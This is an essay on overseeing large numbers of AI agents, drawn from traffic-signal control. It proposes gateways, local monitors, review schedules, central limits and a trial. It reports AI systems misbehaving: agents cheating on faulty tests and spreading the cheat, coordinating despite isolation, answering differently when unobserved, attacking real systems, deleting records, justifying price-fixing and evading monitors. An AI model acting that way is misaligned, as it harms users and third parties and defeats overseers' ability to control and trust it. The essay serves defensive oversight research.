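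### Drivers and agents that adapt

Drivers also respond to what engineers do, sometimes with perverse results. Suppose 3,000 drivers cross a town by one of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a wide road, which always takes 40 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers divide evenly, 1,500 to each route, so every trip takes 15 + 40 = 55 minutes.

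The city then builds a one-minute link that lets drivers take both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try it needs only about 31 minutes, so the others follow. With all 3,000 cars on both narrow roads, the trip takes 30 + 1 + 30 = 61 minutes. No driver gains by switching back, because either old route would now take 70 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. A new road can make every trip slower, even though each driver chooses the fastest route available.

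Drivers adapt to delays, and anyone who sets rules for agents should expect agents to adapt too. But drivers rarely gain anything by making a detector miscount, while an agent that is trying to get a passing score can gain by misleading whoever checks its work. An agent's answers can also depend on who it expects to read them, unlike a magnetic sensor's readings. When researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its actions during the incident, it acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

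More coordination is nearly always welcome between traffic signals, but between agents it can be the failure that oversight is supposed to prevent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, coordinated with one another and reached results that none could have reached alone.

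Cross-checking is less useful for AI agents than for traffic detectors, which seldom break in the same way at the same time. If two agents report the same false figure, comparing their reports won't expose the error.

Not every agent should be treated as an opponent, however. In all four incidents that Anthropic assessed, a single agent pursued its assigned task without trying to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence. One model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, although it usually continued when researchers reran the situation.

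### Average delay and rare harm

Traffic engineers usually try to reduce average delay. Every passing car adds a measurement, so the researchers in Lucerne could compare two systems in two weeks. If a new system had made waits longer, the city could have switched back, and drivers would have lost only a little time.

Oversight of AI agents has to prevent events that almost never occur, so a successful trial proves much less than it does for traffic signals. If reviewers examine 3 million actions and find no harm, the true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as one in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level. An organization whose agents take 200,000 actions an hour would reach 3 million actions in 15 hours. To rule out a rate above one in 100 million, it would need two months without a single harmful action, and a monitor that never missed one.

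Anthropic's search for incidents shows how rare such events can be. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, first flagging 9.2 million for a second review by Claude, and found the four incidents in seven test runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. An earlier search had covered only some 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the models might have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents in six runs, or about one transcript in 23,500. The risk was thousands of times higher in that kind of test, and an average over all the agents' work would have hidden the difference.

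Some harm is also irreversible. The software repository removed the malicious package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. In the incident with Claude Opus 4.7, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A backup might restore the records, but nobody can undo the copying. A review the next morning is good enough for a badly timed signal, but irreversible actions have to be stopped before they happen.

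Delay is therefore sometimes worthwhile. With the earlier team of 18 reviewers, a flagged action waits 43 seconds on average and the review takes another minute. If all 1,018 flagged agents paused until their reviews were finished, the organization would lose about 29 agent-hours every hour, or 0.3% of its agents' time. Measured by average delay, nearly all of that time is wasted, because 1,000 of the flagged actions are harmless. The pauses could still be justified if any of the other 18 actions were irreversible.

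Traffic engineers don't rely on averages for everything. They forbid conflicting green lights even if allowing them would shorten waits, and in Lucerne a separate controller enforced this rule whatever schedule the software chose. Cutting the test environments off from the internet, as intended, would have been a similar hard limit, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents.

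Such limits are harder to specify for agents. An intersection with 12 vehicle movements has 66 pairs of movements, and an engineer can check each one for conflicts. But nobody can list every harmful sequence of actions that an agent with internet access might take. In the four incidents, the instructions did not even state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

### Dangers at the level of the population

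Some dangers arise only when agents affect one another, so a monitor that examines one agent at a time can miss them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating spreads between agents. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. When agents could open a shared record and see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

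A local monitor can judge almost every case correctly while cheating continues to spread among agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record cheated anyway. The rejected code still showed them a method that worked.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round afterwards to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

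These experiments made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest solution could pass every test. The effect also varied by model: Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, although it cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, according to InternetUA. The evidence on whether the effect lasts is mixed. None of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But in a smaller experiment by Vaid, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent continued from the first one's written notes.

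Collusion can be just as hard to detect by monitoring each company separately. Suppose ten companies use agents to set prices, and each company's monitor allows increases of up to 3% a week. If all ten agents raise prices by 2% a week, no monitor flags the increases, but after ten weeks customers pay 22% more. A regulator who compared the ten companies would notice. Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing in a simulated business, although the model had earlier called the practice unethical.

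Agents may not need to communicate to cause this kind of trouble. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs with similar rules reacted alike and briefly erased almost $1 trillion in stock market value. It recommends auditing how similarly a whole population of models behaves, in addition to testing each model.

A group of agents may also acquire abilities that none of its members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI as generally capable as a person could first appear as a network of narrower agents that pass each task to whichever agent is best at it. This could happen gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly when someone introduces a better way of dividing up the work. Tests of individual agents might show no change. The argument is speculative, but the coordination among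 OpenAI's agents makes it harder to dismiss.

Traffic has dangers of this kind too, such as gridlock across a whole district, but engineers can count the vehicles there and find the number at which traffic slows. Oversight has no comparable measure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, but nobody has established what level would be dangerous. The information may also be scattered across organizations. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from many organizations interact on the open internet, failures can appear that no single organization's controls can reach.

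### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from traffic | For overseeing agents | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce hard safety limits separately from the software that optimizes | Survives | Isolation from the internet would probably have prevented all four incidents |
| Keep spare capacity for surges | Survives | Flags wait for reviewers as cars wait at a light, and copies of one model can raise many at once |
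| Measure the state of the whole area | Survives, and matters more | Contagion and collusion may be visible only across many agents |
| Rely on local measurements | Weakens | Some of the evidence comes from the agents being measured |
| Judge a system by its average over a few weeks | Weakens | The worst events may not occur in that time |
| Treat similar parts as a reason for local control | Reverses | Similar agents and monitors share blind spots |
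| Give neighbours more information | Can reverse | A shared record can spread misconduct |

Both reversals concern oversight more than coordination. Gershenson's criteria favour distributed control when the parts are similar, and that may still be right for dividing work among identical agents. But similarity among the monitors that check the work is a weakness, because a trick that gets past one will tend to get past the rest.

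More communication is harmful only in some cases. Even a wrong forecast from the next intersection doesn't lead a signal to ignore its own rules, but in Vaid's experiments, a teammate's accepted cheat apparently led other agents to ignore theirs. Agents can also warn each other. In the networks of 256 agents, some of the planted agents were honest, and when they posted messages about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

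## What would layered oversight of many agents look like?

Power grids leave urgent decisions to local equipment and slower ones to control centres, and an organization could divide oversight of AI agents the same way. Suppose a company has 10,000 agents, in 100 groups of 100, that answer customers, edit their records and pay refunds. The following design for overseeing them has six parts. Companies already use some of these with agents, but the combination is untested.

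### Hard limits outside the agent

In Lucerne, the ordinary signal controller checks every command from the optimizing software before it changes a light. The equivalent for agents is a gateway, a program that holds the passwords and payment credentials. An agent can request a refund of $80, but only the gateway can pay it, after checking the amount, the recipient and the remaining budget. Reid and colleagues also describe a control that lets an agent work without handling private data. The agent uses placeholders, and separate software fills in the real details after checking that the recipient may have them.

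The gateway has to make these checks at the moment an agent acts. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Some agents already have limits like these. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies" in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which cover actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. An AI model enforces them, so they work only when the model recognizes what an action would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in tests of an earlier version, the model missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. Cutting the agent off from the network would have stopped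 all of them, but also any legitimate work that needs the network. Hard limits are most dependable when software can enforce them without interpreting anything, as with a spending cap.

### A monitor close to the agents

The second part is a local monitor, which examines each action that the hard limits allow. Like the controller of an actuated signal, it responds within seconds to what is in front of it. Claude Code's auto mode is a deployed example, and since August 2026 it has been the default on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. It sorts actions in three steps:

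1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because people can review them later.
3. An AI classifier examines everything else. A quick first check leans towards blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

The second check reduced false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but it raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so both miss rates are rough estimates. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to a retry instead of taking up a reviewer's time. This removes much of the work that would overwhelm a single supervisor.

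Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one ordinary permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These results come from real people, whereas Turan's simulation assumed that attention declines. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. People who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. A specialist reviewing a few serious cases would probably do much better than 13.6%, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

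According to the same page, users of Claude Code reject only 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with one of many requests to run a command. Human attention may therefore be more useful for reviewing plans.

### How long can an agent go without a review?

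A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss a pattern that develops slowly, such as an agent giving the same customer a small refund every day. A person or a second AI model should therefore review each agent's whole record from time to time. The traffic rule that overrides the priority index offers a way to schedule these reviews, as in the following untested example.

Lämmer and Helbing use the average arrival rate, a desired interval between green phases and a maximum interval. Suppose that 20 actions an hour is normal for an agent, the desired interval between reviews is 8 hours and the maximum is 24. An agent's review is then due when the number of actions since the last one reaches

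threshold = 20 × 8 × (24 − z) / (24 − 8) = 10 × (24 − z)

where z is the number of hours since the last review. An agent that takes r actions an hour reaches the threshold when r × z = 10 × (24 − z), which gives z = 240/(r + 10). At 60 actions an hour, the review comes after 3.4 hours. At 20 it comes after 8 hours, at 5 after 16, and an agent that does nothing still gets one after 24. However fast an agent works, it can't take more than 240 actions between reviews.

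Volume is a poor stand-in for risk, however. An agent that searches 60 files an hour would get far more scrutiny than one that takes five actions an hour and pays a refund with one of them. A better rule would count points instead of actions. Suppose a file search is worth 0.1 points, an edit or a reply to a customer 1 point and a refund 50, and the norm is 20 points an hour:

| Agent's work in an hour | Points | Review if actions count equally | Review if consequences count |
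|---|---|---|---|
| 60 file searches | 6 | After 3.4 hours | After 15 hours |
| 20 edits to records | 20 | After 8 hours | After 8 hours |
| 4 replies and 1 refund | 54 | After 16 hours | After 3.8 hours |

The order has reversed. An action worth 240 points, such as deleting a customer's account, would always trigger an immediate review. If the action is irreversible, the review is useful only if the gateway holds the action until the review is over. Points for refunds should also depend on the amount, or an agent could avoid attention by combining twenty small refunds into one large one.

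An agent working at r points an hour needs (r + 10)/240 reviews an hour, so the total for a given number of agents depends only on their average pace, however unevenly the work is spread. At an average of 20 points an hour, 10,000 agents need 1,250 reviews an hour. If each review took a person ten minutes, 208 people would have to be on duty at any time. An AI model would therefore have to do the routine reviews and escalate the doubtful ones, passing them to a higher level when they cross a set threshold. If it escalated 2%, people would get 25 reviews an hour, which would keep five reviewers busy 83% of the time.

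### Reports between systems that affect each other

Signals in Lucerne exchange forecasts of arriving vehicles and data on the free road space between signals. Monitors could exchange similar reports wherever one group's work affects another's. If sales agents advertise a wrong price, their monitor could warn the refund group's monitor to expect 400 complaints. The refund monitor could reply that its group can handle 100 an hour. Sending these reports to the monitors is safer than sending them to the agents, because a shared record spread cheating among agents in Vaid's experiments.

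A report should also record where its information came from. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A label showing that an agent had created the file without any source would have made the mistake easier to spot.

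Claude Code already checks handoffs between agents. When one agent delegates a task to another, a classifier checks whether the user's request covers it. Without this check, the second agent's monitor would treat the first agent's instruction as if the user had given it. Before the second agent's results go back, the classifier reviews everything that agent did and adds a warning if something looks wrong.

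These checks cover a chain of agents working for one user. Longer chains can cross several organizations, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that whoever runs the software that assigns the work should keep oversight coherent. Reporting between the monitors of separate groups remains untested.

### A central layer for totals and limits

The central layer watches totals instead of approving individual actions. Suppose each of the 100 groups normally pays about $1,000 a day in refunds, with a typical variation of $200. If a new trick makes every group pay $100 more a day, no local monitor will notice. But when groups vary independently, the total normally varies by only $2,000, so an increase of $10,000 stands out. The central layer could also track which agents communicate with one another, and how much.

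The second job is to limit how many agents enter sensitive areas, as perimeter control limits the cars entering a city centre, and how fast the agents work there. Suppose the company holds large payments for approval and its reviewers can examine 120 an hour. If each agent requests two payments an hour, 50 agents keep the reviewers 83% busy. With 80 agents, the queue would grow by 40 payments every hour. The centre admits 50 and gives the other 30 different work until there is room. It also needs to limit each agent's rate, because 50 agents that sped up to ten requests an hour would send 500 an hour.

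The third job is to set the norms, points and intervals that local monitors use, and to revise them based on the monitors' results. Administrators can already do a simple version of this by choosing Claude Code's default mode for a whole organization, which is how Garner Health switched all 550 employees to auto mode. Limits on the entry of agents are so far only a proposal. Tomašev and colleagues suggest something similar and acknowledge that many of their measures have yet to be fully developed in practice.

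### A simple fallback

Lucerne's controller switches to a stored fixed-time plan if the optimizing computer fails. Claude Code also has a fallback, which is to return to asking the user to approve each action after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it stops.

This fallback has two weaknesses for a large system. First, it returns control to the kind of human approval that caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Second, a limit on total blocks will stop any agent that runs for long enough. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent reaches 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, or 250 hours at 20 actions an hour. A limit on the recent rate of blocks would suit long-running agents better.

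Read-only mode would be a better fallback for the company's 10,000 agents. Agents would finish or undo the step in progress and could then look things up but change nothing. Stopping them altogether is hard because an agent may have started others. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass down to every agent the first one created, and that agents have a limited lifespan in case the signal fails. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents whose actions are irreversible.

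The fallback also needs a trigger that does not depend on the monitor's own health reports, since FirstEnergy's operators assumed that silent alarms meant nothing was wrong. The centre could send each monitor a known harmful action every ten minutes. A monitor that catches 90% of these will miss three in a row by chance about once every eight days, but five in a row only about once every two years. Switching to read-only mode after five misses would cause few false alarms, but a monitor could be broken for up to 50 minutes before the switch. Easier test cases, which a working monitor never misses, would allow a faster response.

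### Monitors that fail for different reasons

Monitors that share one AI model can fail together, much as FirstEnergy's backup server failed soon after it took over the stalled alarm program. To avoid this, *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls for different kinds of evidence, more than one way of observing the agents, and separate authority for each supervisor. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that monitoring by AI finds problems but doesn't necessarily prevent them, which is another reason to put hard limits first.

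Using models from several developers may not be enough. The agents in AI Village came from different companies, and the false contact list spread among them anyway. Giving the monitors different information may be more useful. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, and adding them back, along with the output of the agent's tools, made the classifier worse at catching unauthorized actions. A second monitor could check the agent's reasoning instead. An agent might get past the first monitor if its actions looked harmless, or past the second if it hid its intentions, but getting past both would be harder.

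The company could add a third check that uses no AI model, such as comparing refunds with bank records. Developers have tried each kind of monitor on agents, but no one knows how often all three would miss the same action.

### Three published proposals

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market, separate from the open internet. The market's rules would provide some of the oversight. For example, an agent might pay a fee to add text to a shared database, and the fee would be high if 95% of the text repeated what was already there. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond and lose it if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence. Agents that run code could reach agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway.

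Several independent organizations would oversee the market, with the authority to investigate and intervene. They would also monitor the network of interactions for clusters of agents that become unusually capable together. Prices could spread information without a central planner, much as frequency does in a power grid. But someone has to estimate the harm before charging for it, and safer agents may lose business if their checks make them slower and more expensive. The paper also warns that a powerful group, or the agents themselves, could capture the infrastructure that enforces the rules.

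*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) makes a more exact and much narrower proposal. It counts an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to that outcome, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A decision process has k-oversight if every possible harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

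In their example, six factories discharge waste one after another into three lakes. Each factory can choose between two lakes, and four factories can reach each lake. The fish in a lake die only if all four discharge into it. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. If the first agent sends one load to each lake, the remaining factories can add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives four. The second agent can save the fish in the same way. If fish die, both agents are responsible, so the arrangement has two-oversight. A single agent in charge of all six factories would provide only one-oversight.

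Mohsen and Naumov prove that whenever k-oversight is possible, k agents are enough to provide it. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable division of decisions or shows that none exists. For example, suppose a refund request goes to five reviewers in turn and any one of them can release the money. If the first approves a fraudulent refund, none of the five counts as responsible, because the other four could still have approved it if the first had refused. If two named reviewers must both agree, each can stop the refund, so both are responsible and there is more oversight than with the five reviewers who had no veto.

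The definition covers anyone who could have prevented harm, however unlikely they were to do so. For example, two copies of one model can both have a veto and both overlook the same fraud. The algorithm also needs a complete map of the possible decisions, which exists for a refund procedure but not for an agent with access to the internet. Mohsen and Naumov present mathematical results and do not test the idea on deployed agents.

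Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to act. Their August 2026 framework distinguishes three situations:

- One organization governs all the agents and can impose any control it likes.
- Several organizations share an environment under agreed rules. Each keeps signed records of its own agents' actions, and a shared system watches for patterns across all of them.
- Agents meet strangers on the open internet, where nobody can impose rules on everyone. Each organization has to treat the others' agents as untrusted.

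The company's design fits the first situation. If its agents began to negotiate with suppliers' agents, the central layer would need an agreement with the suppliers, including a waiting period before deals became final. Reid and colleagues list possible controls and leave the choice to each organization. They also found that few organizations deliberately connect agents from different parts of the business, which means much of the framework applies to systems that are still rare.

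### Objections to layers

More layers could make it unclear who is to blame. A local reviewer may assume the centre will catch a mistake, while the centre assumes the reviewer already has. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) limits its account of responsibility to a single person in charge, because the analysis does not extend easily to shared oversight. The veto rule helps with single decisions. For everything else, the company would have to name one person responsible for each group of agents and one for each threshold the centre sets. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law handles a similar problem by holding the firm liable as a whole, which compensates victims but doesn't prevent confusion inside the firm.

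Local monitors can also come to apply different rules. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to let commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. Auto mode ignores such broad exceptions but keeps narrow ones. A central layer could do the same, letting groups make exceptions that don't defeat the purpose of the rule. It could also send the same test case to every group and compare their decisions.

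Gardhouse and colleagues point out that oversight can take so many resources that it undermines the reason for using agents, which is that they work by themselves. Local AI monitors may need fewer resources than the human approvals they replace. Anthropic says that teams and enterprises that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although they chose to adopt it and may differ in other ways. At the software company in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, so the monitor intervened fairly rarely, but this doesn't show whether it was right to. The central layer takes additional resources without a similar saving, so the failures it prevents have to justify adding it.

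The most serious objection is probably that someone has to set these thresholds, and a bad one can do harm. In Korecki's simulation of Atlanta, halving the intervals of the traffic override made trips three times as long as they were with no override. If the company halved its review intervals to 4 and 12 hours, reviews would double to 2,500 an hour. A monitor that can handle 2,000 an hour would fall another 500 behind every hour, so agents would soon wait longer under the stricter rule than under the old one.

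Agents can also game fixed thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any limit they can infer, and recommend keeping the limits hidden and changing them. Random extra reviews would serve the same purpose and are easier to explain to the people who run the system. Foster treats choosing a threshold as weighing the drawbacks of interrupting an agent against the risk of letting it continue. The Singapore Consensus suggests relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. That works for common mistakes, but an agent's clean record over a few thousand actions is weak evidence that it won't cause a rare disaster.

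### A trial of three arrangements

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that there is no published evidence base for measuring how well people oversee systems of several agents. A trial could start to build one. Suppose 1,000 agents, in ten groups, do customer-service work in a closed copy of a company's systems, where no real money can move. They take 20,000 actions an hour, and researchers plant 30 harmful ones among them. Ten people are available to review flags, and each flag takes four minutes to review.

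Under the single supervisor, one monitor covers all the agents and the ten reviewers share a queue. Under local oversight, each group has its own monitor and one reviewer, and the groups exchange nothing. The layered arrangement has local monitors that exchange reports, as well as a small centre, and the ten reviewers are divided between the groups and the centre. All three use the same AI models, hard limits, computing budget and tuning time. Tuning time is equal because the first test in Halle showed that a poorly tuned baseline can make the method compared with it look better than it is.

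If the monitors flag 90% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones, the reviewers get about 127 flags an hour and can handle 150. The researchers then test each arrangement under three conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers change | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | Nothing | Harmful actions carried out, harmless actions blocked, reviewers' hours and computing costs |
| Surge | All actions, including harmful ones, double for an hour | Longest wait for a review, harmful actions carried out meanwhile, time to clear the backlog |
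| Failed monitor | A monitor keeps raising false alarms but stops recognizing harm | Time until someone notices, harmful actions carried out before then, number of groups affected |

In the surge, the single supervisor would end the hour about 104 flags behind and need another four and a half hours to catch up. The trial would measure, among other things, whether the other arrangements recover faster.

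A fair failed-monitor test needs two versions. In the first version, one monitor breaks. The single supervisor can then no longer monitor any of the 1,000 agents, while local oversight loses only 100, so local oversight is almost bound to look better. In the second, a faulty update disables every monitor that runs on the same model. Local oversight would then fail as completely as the single supervisor, and only an independent check could reveal the failure.

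Some measures apply under all conditions. The researchers could plant the same action in several groups and count how often the decisions differ. After each harmful action, they could ask staff separately who should have stopped it and record how often the answers agree. They could also plant an agent that cheats and count how many others copy it.

The researchers would need about 700 planted actions for each arrangement to tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 15% with reasonable confidence. At 30 an hour, that takes about three working days under normal load. Testing during surges would take longer because each surge lasts only an hour. The planted actions would have to be varied, since 700 versions of one trick would test little more than one blind spot. Some runs should also contain far fewer planted actions, because reviewers who see one every few minutes are likely to stay more alert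 than they would at work.

The strongest evidence against the layered design would be that a single, well-tuned supervisor let through no more harm than the layers did, both during the surges and after each kind of monitor failure. The company could then do without the extra layers and their cost.
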